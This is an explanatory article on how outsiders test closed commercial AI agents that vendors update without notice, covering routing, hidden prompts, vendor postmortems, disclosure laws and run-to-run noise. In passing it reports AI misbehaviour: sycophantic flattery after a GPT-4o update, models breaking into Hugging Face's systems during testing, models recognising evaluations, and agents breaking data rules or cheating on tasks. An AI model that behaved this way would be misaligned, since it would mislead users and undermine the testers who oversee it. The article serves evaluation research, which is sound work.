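# Independent evaluation of closed commercial AI agents that update without notice

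## What is a closed agent, and why do outsiders test it?

A closed agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools, such as searching the web, running code or paying for a hotel room. The public can reach it only through its vendor's app or programming interface. The vendor is the company that builds or sells the agent, such as OpenAI for ChatGPT or Anthropic for Claude. It controls the updates and withholds the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how the model responds) and most of the instructions and software around the model.

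Third-party evaluators are people and organizations outside the vendor who give the agent tasks and record what it does, often without the vendor's invitation. Most have black-box access, which means they can only send inputs and observe outputs. The vendor can change the agent at any time while keeping the same product name. A silent update is a change that can alter the agent's behaviour and that users aren't told about when it happens.

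### One request, step by step

Suppose a user opens an agent's app and types "Find a refundable room in Lyon for under 120 euros and book it." That sentence is the only part of the input the user knows for certain. The vendor's software puts other text before it, most importantly the system prompt, a set of instructions that might, for instance, require the agent to ask before spending money. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) write in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that, to their knowledge, the overwhelming majority of closed chat products use a hidden and undocumented system prompt, and that Claude is one of the few for which the vendor publishes any part of it. Some products also adapt to a user's past conversations, so two people who type the same words may send different inputs. Small differences in a prompt can change a model's output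 a great deal, so a tester with a new account may get behaviour that a customer of two years never sees.

The text then goes to a model, but the product name doesn't identify which one. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a deeper reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needs and any explicit request to think hard. OpenAI kept training the router on live signals, such as users switching models by hand. Once a user reached a usage limit, a "mini" version of each model handled the remaining queries. Fortune (2025) reported that many users had assumed GPT-5 was a single model. OpenAI already planned to merge the parts into one model, so these details may not describe its current products, but routing can mislead testers of any product that uses it. An evaluator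 who sends several hundred prompts from one account in an afternoon could cross the limit halfway through and finish the test on a weaker system.

Routing can also change a result while every model stays the same. In a hypothetical example, the strong model gets 2% of bookings wrong and the cheap one gets 10% wrong. If the router sends 80% of requests to the strong model, the overall failure rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%. If the vendor changes the split to half and half, perhaps to save money in a busy week, the rate rises to 6%. An outsider sees more failures but can't see the cause directly.

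The model that receives the request computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The vendor's software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Some programming interfaces have released the logarithms of these probabilities (logprobs), but app users get only the finished text. Michaelov and colleagues note that vendors generally do not disclose the rule for picking tokens, and even an interface with adjustable settings does not offer fully repeatable output. Nondeterminism is the variation in output that remains when a tester sends the same input to the same system. Many products also generate "reasoning" before the answer and hide some or all of it.

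The harness makes the system an agent. It is the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions and runs it step by step. To book a hotel room, the model outputs a call to a search tool, and the harness runs the search and returns the results. The model then outputs another call, such as one to open a hotel's page, and this repeats until the room is booked or the attempt fails. The vendor decides how much of this the user can see. The app may show each page as the agent opens it, or only a line saying that a search took place. A tester who runs a dummy hotel site has a better record, because the site's logs include every visit and every form the agent submitted, whatever the app shows.

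Safety filters can intervene at several points. In its system card for GPT-Live, a family of voice models, OpenAI describes a layer that can steer or interrupt a response when it detects potentially unsafe content, play a spoken safety message, or in higher-risk cases end the conversation. A refusal from a filter can look to a user like a refusal from the model, but the vendor can loosen the filter without changing the model. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which launched an index of how well models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones, treats refusals by the programming interface separately from refusals by the model.

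An outsider sees only the first input, the last output and whatever the vendor chooses to display between them. Michaelov and colleagues call this the credit assignment problem, because outsiders cannot reliably tell whether the behaviour comes from the language model, the prompt, the tools or the filters. They cite earlier research in which a model did better at arithmetic once it had a calculator. An outsider who saw only the scores might have concluded that the model had itself become better at arithmetic. A tester can still evaluate the whole product if it doesn't change during testing, but cannot say why it behaves as it does.

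### The app, the programming interface and the pre-release version

A tester may reach an agent through the consumer app, the programming interface or a pre-release version. Most people use the consumer app, which runs with the vendor's own system prompt, harness, router and filters. The programming interface lets a developer's software send requests to an endpoint, an address through which the vendor serves a given model. The tester usually supplies the instructions and tools, and often the entire harness. Many interfaces also allow version pinning, in which the tester requests a dated model version that the vendor says will stay the same. The vendor shares a pre-release version with selected evaluators before launch.

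Results from the programming interface don't transfer well to the app, or the other way round. An evaluator might connect a model to a home-made harness through the programming interface and find that it books non-refundable rooms in 5% of trials. In the app the rate could be lower, because the vendor's system prompt requires a confirmation before payment, or higher, because the router sends hotel bookings to a cheaper model. The 5% figure describes the vendor's model in the evaluator's harness, a combination that perhaps no customer uses. Likewise, a good record in the app is weak evidence about the thousands of other products that companies build on the same endpoint with their own prompts and tools.

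Pre-release versions often differ from the released product in their safeguards. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an essay from the research organisation FAR.AI, distinguishes tests run before a vendor adds safety measures from tests run afterwards. The early tests show what dangerous things the model can do, which matters if someone later gets around the safeguards or steals the model. The later tests check whether the safeguards work. However, a model may look safe in the later tests only because it lacks a dangerous capability, so the same safeguards could still fail on a more capable successor.

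Working conditions further limit pre-release testing. Evaluators told Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that vendors sometimes gave them days where they used to have weeks, and often one endpoint with a cap on requests, which they shared with other testers. Until recently, invited evaluators often worked on the final checkpoint, the last saved copy of the model before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo, which itself sells and performs such evaluations, argues that this is too late for some of the worst risks. Its example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during OpenAI's own safety testing. No test of a finished model could have caught that. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation nonprofit METR,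 told Axios he was also worried that models are learning to recognise when evaluators are testing them, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to ordinary use, even if the vendor changes nothing.

### Invited and uninvited evaluators

Uninvited evaluators test with the same access as any customer. Academics have done this the longest. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues at Stanford ran 24 language models through the same five benchmarks, which covered risks from fraud to harassment, for *HELM Safety* (2024). Journalists and consumer groups also run tests, usually by typing into the app as their readers would. Public bodies do too. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress. These testers don't answer to the vendor, but they depend on accounts that the vendor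 can close. Speakers at a 2024 workshop, summarised in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), wanted a safe harbour for them, meaning a promise or law that protects good-faith testers from lawsuits, account suspension or both.

Invited evaluators work by agreement with the vendor. They include government institutes, as well as nonprofits and companies under contract. Lama Ahmad of OpenAI told the same workshop that the company drew on three outside sources: a network of "red teamers" who attack a system to find new risks, specialists such as the AI safety institutes who assess particular subjects, and independent research that OpenAI supports. In the newest arrangement, an embedded evaluator works inside the vendor with access close to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced such access for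 a team from METR and named SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as further evaluators. Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise in frontier models and no equity in the company they evaluate.

An invitation from a company lets evaluators look deeper but makes them somewhat dependent on it. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), the METR reviewers worked solely from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part of the review. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers say they changed no conclusion, but the company still held a redaction right, the contractual power to remove specified information from an evaluator's report before publication. Speaking of evaluators in general, Chan told Axios that because companies grant access voluntarily, "you have to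 stay on their good side."

Invited testing is also harder for others to check. Kaiyom and colleagues complained in 2024 that the wider research community could not corroborate the pre-release tests that METR, Apollo and others had run for Anthropic and OpenAI, and that the UK AI Safety Institute had published results for five models without naming them. If a test is uninvited and the product is public, a rival team could at least have run the same test on the same day.

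Commercial testing firms blur the division. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has published 78 reports so far, one for each new release the firm measures. One of its benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. Such a firm can publish results about a vendor while selling it services, so a reader has reason to ask who paid for what.

### What outside tests add, and why vendors keep secrets

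Vendors test their own systems extensively and can use methods that outsiders cannot, such as monitoring a training run. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed sets of test questions, monitoring during training and deployment, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour.

Outsiders test these agents because vendors have a stake in their own results and can miss problems. "Companies write their own tests and they grade themselves," Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, said at the workshop Stanford HAI described. A vendor can choose flattering tests without being dishonest, simply by testing what it has worked on. Kaiyom and colleagues cite a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which were used in evaluations of leading models as of March 2024. Each vendor reported its own narrow selection, which made rivals nearly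 impossible to compare. An outsider can run the same test on every product. Anthropic acknowledges part of the problem in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), which says that when the company calls a model safer than the last, it means the model scored better on tests that someone built, and the claim is only as sound as those tests.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that vendors have brought in outside researchers to identify safety loopholes the companies had missed, and that these evaluators' work has revealed more about the companies and raised public awareness of risks. NPR's main example is METR's November 2026 report on how far Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own model development, which led to calls for regulation. METR was an invited evaluator, so this example is better evidence for the value of inside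 access than for the value of testing from outside. Even invited access may fall short. Researchers told NPR that OpenAI's new programme for embedded assessors was much narrower than the "employee-like access" its chief executive had promised.

Vendors give reasons for keeping the rest closed. Anthropic writes that some safety information could help malicious actors and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. The security argument is strongest for the filters, since an attacker who knows what a filter looks for can word requests to avoid it. The trade-secret argument covers the training methods and the harness, which a competitor could copy in much less time than they took to develop. Evaluators keep secrets for similar reasons. Gray Swan, for example, withholds its test questions so that they stay out of models' training data. But neither argument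 easily justifies hiding every fact. The date on which a vendor changed its system prompt would be of little use to an attacker or a rival, but it could be more useful to a tester than anything else the vendor disclosed.

### The system tested and the system in use

Someone who tests a closed agent can keep the transcripts but, unlike a laboratory testing a toaster, can't keep the product to test again next year. The vendor controls the agent and may replace the model, reword the system prompt or retire the product. Once a model is gone, nobody can repeat work done on it. Michaelov and colleagues draw the strict conclusion that findings reliably apply only to the particular runs of the particular system tested.

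Readers want to know about the agent they will use tomorrow, but publishing test results takes time. GAO tested four platforms in spring 2026, dated its report 16 October and released it to the public on 18 November. The products could have changed in the half a year or so between testing and release.

Unannounced updates affect some claims about an agent more than others. "In May the agent booked a non-refundable room against instructions" remains true after any update, and Michaelov and colleagues accept closed systems as sufficient for this kind of proof, in which one case shows that something can happen. "The agent ignores instructions in 4% of bookings" is a claim about the present, so it holds only if every part of the system that affects bookings has stayed the same since the test. The test itself cannot show that. An outsider can gather some evidence by running the same prompts again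 later and applying a two-sample test, which checks statistically whether two sets of outputs come from the same distribution, but the rest of the evidence is in the vendor's records.

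## What changes when a vendor updates an agent, and who is told?

A vendor can alter a hotel-booking agent in at least nine places without changing its name.

| Part | What a change can alter |
|---|---|
| Weights | Knowledge, reasoning, tone and willingness to refuse, often several at once |
| System prompt | Tone, length, political slant, when the agent asks before acting |
| Default settings, such as reasoning effort | How long the model works before it answers, and so its accuracy, speed and cost |
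| Routing | Which model or server handles a request |
| Filters | Which requests and answers the product blocks |
| Tools | What the agent can look up and do, and the text it reads on the way |
| Memory | How much the model still has in view of earlier steps and conversations |
| Serving software | How the product picks each token; faults here can put stray words into good answers |
| Numerical precision (how many binary digits the chips use for each number) | The exact probability of each token, and sometimes which token ranks highest |

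Vendors have published detailed accounts of several updates that went wrong. These accounts are the best evidence about silent updates, but they overrepresent failures that users noticed. Vendors would probably never publicly explain an update that made an agent slightly worse at something few people check.

### GPT-4o, April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's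 *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

A tester running one long evaluation that week would have tested the old model, the new model, the new model with a revised prompt, and then the old model again, all under the name GPT-4o. On the days when OpenAI was switching, different users could have had different versions.

The fault came from training. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their responses and reinforcing the ones that score well. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery. The updated model did well on the company's test sets, and the small group of users who tried it early liked it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch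 test for flattery and released the update.

OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. It had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. It then promised to announce updates to ChatGPT's models, "whether 'subtle' or not", and to list their known limitations. OpenAI did not mention routers, filters or system prompts in this promise, although it had just used a system prompt to change the whole product's behaviour overnight.

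### Claude's serving bugs, August and September 2025

Anthropic's models got worse in the summer of 2025 because of faults in the software that ran them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping bugs. From 5 August, Anthropic misrouted 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for an upcoming version with a much longer input limit, which made the answers worse. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers made the misrouting much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

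A misconfiguration on 25 August caused some servers to assign high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context. Some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an answer.

The remaining bug involved numerical precision. Claude's software computed token probabilities in 16-bit numbers, but a compiler (the program that translates code for the chips) converted some steps to 32 bits. Different steps could then rank different tokens highest, and the most likely token was sometimes dropped from the list of candidates. Anthropic had patched one form of this bug in December 2024. In late August 2025 it rewrote the code and removed the patch, which exposed a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, depending on what the chip had run before and whether engineers had turned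 on debugging tools.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish these reports from the usual complaints and did not open an investigation until late in the month. Its benchmarks missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. On 12 September, 38 days after the first bug appeared, Anthropic announced in a status page entry, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the root causes.

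An outside test could easily have missed the routing error. At a rate of 0.8%, a run of 100 independent requests has about a 45% chance (0.992^100) of containing no affected request. The true chance was probably higher for a single tester, because routing was "sticky". If one of a user's requests went to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too, while other users saw nothing wrong. The rate also varied by seller, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

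### Claude Code, spring 2026

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, resembles the hotel-booking agent more than a chatbot does. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that users described very different symptoms depending on when they used it and which features they used. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces these problems to three changes in the product around the model.

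On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long thinking sometimes made the app appear frozen. In its own tests, medium effort had shown slightly lower intelligence and much less delay. The company reversed the decision on 7 April.

On 26 March, Anthropic changed how the agent handled memory. If a session had been idle for over an hour, the harness was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, to make resuming cheaper. Because of a bug, the harness cleared the reasoning again on every later turn. The agent kept editing code with less and less record of its reasons for doing so, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

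On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm. In a broader set of tests run later, performance fell by 3% on one test, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

Given these dates, someone who benchmarked Claude Code between 4 March and 20 April could have been testing any of five configurations: lower effort alone, lower effort with the memory bug, the bug alone, neither, or the new prompt line. The API was unaffected throughout, so someone testing the same models through it would have found nothing wrong. Two unrelated internal experiments also hid the memory bug from Anthropic's engineers. After finding the bug, the company said more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code.

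Only the change in reasoning effort came with an explanation to users, in a dialog box inside the product. Most users still stayed on the new default, and Anthropic had to add more notices to make the setting clearer.

### Grok's system prompt, 2025

xAI's chatbot Grok replies to users on the social network X, and three edits to its instructions in 2025 changed its political output within hours. In February, users noticed that the prompt told Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone, and the company reversed it, as Fortune (2025) reported. Users could catch this one because xAI left Grok's prompt open for them to read.

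On 14 May, at about 3:15 in the morning Pacific time, someone changed the prompt again, and Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI called the edit unauthorised in a statement that Gizmodo quoted the next day. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, the company then promised to publish its system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. Around the same time, Grok also questioned the death toll of the Holocaust. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not said whether the same edit was responsible, so outsiders had no way to tell.

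A published prompt is useful evidence of a change, but a tester can't assume that it contains everything the model receives. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the 4 July weekend xAI added an instruction to Grok's public prompt to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Grok afterwards posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. However, xAI blamed an update that had brought in a set of deprecated instructions, which were live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. One of the lines xAI identified, quoted by Willison (2025), told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". This resembles the public instruction but isn't the same text. xAI itself had to remove lines one at a time and compare the results to find the lines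 responsible.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers, 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known attempt to measure from outside how vendor updates change a model. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and the cheaper GPT-3.5. OpenAI offered both versions as dated snapshots through its API, so the researchers could send identical questions to each. They kept the default system prompt and reduced the randomness of the output.

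In the first version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Confino (2023), in *Over just a few months*, reported this as a fall from 98% to 2% on "a simple math problem". Many frustrated users took it as proof that OpenAI had made the model worse.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University then found that all 500 test numbers were prime. A model can get full marks on such a test by always answering "prime", without doing any arithmetic, while a model that always answers "composite" gets zero. They also tested the models on 500 composite numbers for *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023). The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed prime, and the June version almost always guessed composite. They judged both versions of both models equally awful at the task.

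When Chen and colleagues revised their test to use 500 primes and 500 composites, GPT-4's accuracy fell by less, from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The new scores are consistent with the old ones. In June, GPT-4 got 2.4% of the primes and 99.8% of the composites right, which averages to 51.1%. If the March version still got 97.6% of the primes right, it must have got 70.4% of the composites right, since (97.6 + 70.4) / 2 = 84.0.

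But 70.4% is far too high for a model that almost always guesses "prime". The two teams tested different composites, which probably explains the discrepancy. Chen and colleagues chose theirs at random between 1,000 and 20,000. More than half of the composites in that range are even, and about 95% have a factor below 30. Narayanan and Kapoor had removed every number with a factor that small. The March version could apparently detect that 16,450 is even, and guessed "prime" when it found no small factor. The same two versions of GPT-4 therefore show a collapse, a moderate decline or hardly any difference in ability, depending on which numbers the tester picks.

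Narayanan and Kapoor explain the result by separating capability, what a model can do, from behaviour, what it does in response to a particular prompt. Models acquire most of their capabilities in an expensive initial training run that vendors don't repeat for an existing model. Vendors then regularly adjust behaviour by fine-tuning, which is cheaper. Fine-tuning can bring out or suppress a capability.

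The length of the answers supports this reading. The prompt asked GPT-4 to think step by step. Its answers averaged 638 characters in March but only four in June, because the model just answered yes or no. Writing out the steps had raised the March version's accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%. The two teams disagree about the quality of those steps. Narayanan and Kapoor point to an answer that lists every possible divisor of 19,997 and then says none of them works, without dividing by any. Chen and colleagues checked eight answers by hand and found the logic mostly sound, with seven correct conclusions.

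The programming test is a clearer example. The researchers gave GPT-4 a set of 50 easy problems and counted how often its code ran and passed the tests exactly as written. Its score fell from 52% to 10% because the June version had started wrapping its code in formatting marks, which display well in a chat window but stop the code from running. When the researchers removed everything that wasn't code, the score instead rose from 52% to 70%, so the model had become better at programming even though it was worse at following the instruction to write only code.

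Chen and colleagues also tested a simple agent that used the models to search Wikipedia and answer questions that needed several facts. With GPT-4, it gave exactly the right answer 1.2% of the time in March and 37.8% in June. In one March example, the model found the answer but wrote it in a format that the harness couldn't read, so the agent returned an error. With GPT-3.5, the agent's score fell by almost nine points. On a medical exam, GPT-4's score fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers were different, so a fairly steady average can hide many changes in individual answers.

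Narayanan and Kapoor showed that the paper contained no evidence of lost capability, which is weaker than showing that GPT-4 had lost none. They acknowledge that this may be little comfort to a company whose software worked in March and failed in June. Later work has found changes that matter more than formatting. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through a model name that the vendor can point at new versions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

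### Why vendors don't announce every change

Some changes are urgent, and OpenAI had good reason to change GPT-4o's prompt on a Sunday night before writing a notice about it. But urgency justifies delaying a notice only by hours or days, and a vendor can still publish the time of the change afterwards, as OpenAI did.

Vendors also release changes in stages. OpenAI tries new models on a small number of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, and Anthropic deploys first to small "canary" groups to catch faults. A product may therefore change at different times for different users, and many of the changes tried never reach the public. An evaluator whose account is included in a trial is testing a product that most customers don't have, and may never find out.

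Cost and speed are the most contentious reasons for changing an agent. Users have long suspected vendors of quietly weakening models to save money, which OpenAI denied in 2023. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 postmortem that it never reduces model quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Six months later, it changed a setting in Claude Code, knowingly accepting slightly worse results in exchange for speed. This didn't contradict its statement, because the model was the same and users could restore the old setting, but it shows that a promise about the model gives limited assurance about the product.

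A vendor can't announce a fault it hasn't noticed, but it could still publish a dated log of what it deployed. Anthropic knew about its 29 August traffic change that day, but considered it routine and took some time to connect it with the jump in complaints. Most entries in such a log would be just as routine, and few users would read it, but a tester with an odd result from 30 August could have found the previous day's change and considered it as a possible cause.

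### What the law requires

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the largest models to publish a transparency report when they release a new model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including fine-tuning. The report must give basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The report does not have to describe how the model's everyday behaviour has changed.

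The law doesn't define "substantially modified". Each large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it decides when a modification is big enough to report. The vendor therefore sets its own threshold, but outsiders can read the rule and check the vendor against it. A separate California law covers generative AI systems more widely and also applies to a "substantial modification", according to the official digest in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025). That law requires developers to publish documentation about their training data, which would not reveal a new prompt or router.

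In Europe, vendors can sign the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories write a Model Report for each of their most advanced models, explaining why the model's "systemic" risks are acceptable. They must update the report when they have reason to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation. The Code is more specific than California's law about what might do so. Its examples are further training, access to additional tools, an increase in the computing power the model uses to answer, and a material change in how other systems use it. If signatories make such a change deliberately, they must finish the new risk assessment and report before releasing it. They must also update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Each update includes a dated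 log of changes.

These reports go to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees such models, normally within five business days of an update. The public gets summaries "as necessary". The AI Office may therefore know about a change before outside testers detect it.

Most of the changes described above would probably fall below both thresholds. Both sets of rules are mainly about the model and its most severe risks, but the Grok edits changed a prompt, and Anthropic's serving bugs changed the software around its models. The GPT-4o update is the most likely to qualify because it involved new training, though it predates the rules, and OpenAI thought it too subtle to announce, let alone to treat as substantial. Claude Code's lower reasoning effort reduced the computing power used for each answer, whereas the Code's example is an increase in computing power. A new tool that let an agent spend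 money might count in Europe if it materially affected the risk assessment. A router change that raised the hotel agent's failure rate from 3.6% to 6% would almost certainly not count in either place.

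## Why does the same test give different results?

Agents often score differently on a repeated test even when nobody has changed them. Some of the variation comes from the way models produce text, and some from the websites, tools and computers involved in the test. An evaluator needs to know how large these effects are before concluding that the vendor has silently updated the agent.

### Random sampling

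The vendor's software usually picks each token at random, according to probabilities the model computes. Suppose that when the hotel-booking agent names its choice, the model assigns 62% to one hotel, 35% to another and 3% to a third. Two identical requests would then lead to different hotels about half the time (1 − 0.62² − 0.35² − 0.03² = 0.49).

Many programming interfaces let developers reduce this randomness with a setting called temperature. A low temperature favours the most likely tokens, and at zero the software always picks the most likely one. Even at temperature zero, the same input often gives different outputs, although in theory the output should always be the same.

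### Why outputs vary at temperature zero

Computers store a model's numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1230 + 4 = 1234, which rounds to 1230, and adding another 4 gives 1230 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1230 + 8 = 1238, which rounds to 1240.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He for the AI company Thinking Machines, shows that unpredictable timing among a chip's many cores is mostly not why the order of calculations varies, though this is a common explanation. A chip that repeated the same large multiplication 1,000 times gave exactly the same result each time.

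The variation comes from other people's requests. A server saves time by processing several requests together in a batch, and the fastest way to split up the sums depends on the size of the batch, which depends on how many people are using the service. A tester's request can therefore produce slightly different probabilities at noon and at midnight, even with the same model, prompt and settings. These differences can change which token ranks first when two are almost equally likely.

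To measure the effect, Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". After 1,000 tokens there were 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times.

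The company then rewrote the arithmetic so that it added numbers in the same order at every batch size, and all 1,000 answers matched. In a separate speed test, the fix increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42, though the company had put little effort into optimising it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for people who run models on their own servers. Someone testing a closed agent can't turn on such a mode because the vendor runs the server. Unlike the precision bug that affected Claude in 2025, this variation is part of normal operation, so a vendor has no fault to report.

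### How a small difference grows

An agent acts on its own earlier output, so a small difference in wording that would barely change a chatbot's answer can lead an agent to different actions. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of the same agent at temperature zero, both with the task of adding a feature to Django, a tool for building websites. The model's output was identical for 93 tokens, and then one run continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run looked only in the file it assumed was relevant, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory, examined the code more carefully and succeeded.

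Two runs of the same test are more likely to diverge when the task is longer. If a hotel booking takes 30 steps, and at each step there is a 2% chance that the agent's choices in the two runs will differ in a way that matters, the runs will diverge 45% of the time (1 − 0.98³⁰).

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much scores vary when the same test is repeated. They tested three models in two harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. They ran each combination ten times at temperature zero and ten times at the temperature recommended for the model, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst scores from the same set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Two of the three models ran on the researchers' own servers, so a vendor's update couldn't explain their variation.

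Setting the temperature to zero didn't make the scores steadier, and it made one agent much worse. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the problems at its recommended temperature but 20.4% at zero. A tester who uses temperature zero to get repeatable results may therefore measure an agent that few customers use, and the results still won't be repeatable.

A steady average can also hide erratic results on individual tasks. In the other harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the problems on an average run. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times. The agent's overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but on 16 of the 32 test scenarios it passed in some runs and failed in others.

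A journalist who tries a task only once is the most exposed to this variation. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one attempt at an expense claim and 0.10 on another. A Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. With one attempt each, either model could have looked far better than the other.

Repeating a test a few times may not be enough to rank two agents. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six combinations of agent and model 52 times. Results typically varied more between identical runs than the average results varied between combinations. When the researchers compared two agents on the same model using three runs of each, the worse agent came out ahead in 28% to 44% of possible comparisons. They estimate that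 telling such agents apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. The models ran on outside companies' servers, so changes there could have caused some of the variation.

Small samples also miss rare rule violations. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules, for example by training on data meant only for checking the program. Those ten included the seven highest-scoring runs. At that rate, a tester who ran an agent three times would see no violation about 91% of the time.

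### When the test conditions change

The computer an agent works on can affect its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested the same Claude model and harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six limits on computing resources. The score was six points higher with no limit than with the strictest one, partly because technical failures fell from 5.8% of tasks to 0.5%. Generous limits also let the agent use methods that needed a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages.

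Anthropic has also noticed that pass rates change with the time of day, probably because its API responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, although it hasn't measured this effect. Outside evaluators can't easily reserve hardware for their tests, as a vendor can. Anthropic suggests running tests at several times and on several days to average out the noise.

*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) points out that an agent's input includes its tools and the initial state of its surroundings as well as the prompt. For the hotel-booking agent, that state includes the rooms on sale. If Lyon's last refundable room under 120 euros sells out between March and June, an unchanged agent that succeeded in March will fail in June. It could also fail because a booking site has added a pop-up that it can't close.

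Published benchmarks have this problem too, because their tasks often depend on outside software that keeps changing. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, reports defects of various kinds in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised agents' scores by up to 12 points but hardly changed the ranking of the 19 agents tested. This suggests that comparing several agents on the same version of a benchmark is more reliable than comparing one agent's scores on two versions.

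For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's maintainers removed eight tasks, two of them because solutions had become public, and repaired 19 others. They also adopted three-part version numbers. When the first number changes, testers must run the agents again. When the second changes, they only need to regrade the old runs, and when the third changes, the old results remain valid.

Personalisation can let a tester's earlier runs affect later results. If a tester complains after the first run that a room the agent booked wasn't refundable, an agent with memory may check the refund terms more carefully on the second. The tester can avoid this by turning memory off or opening a new account for each run.

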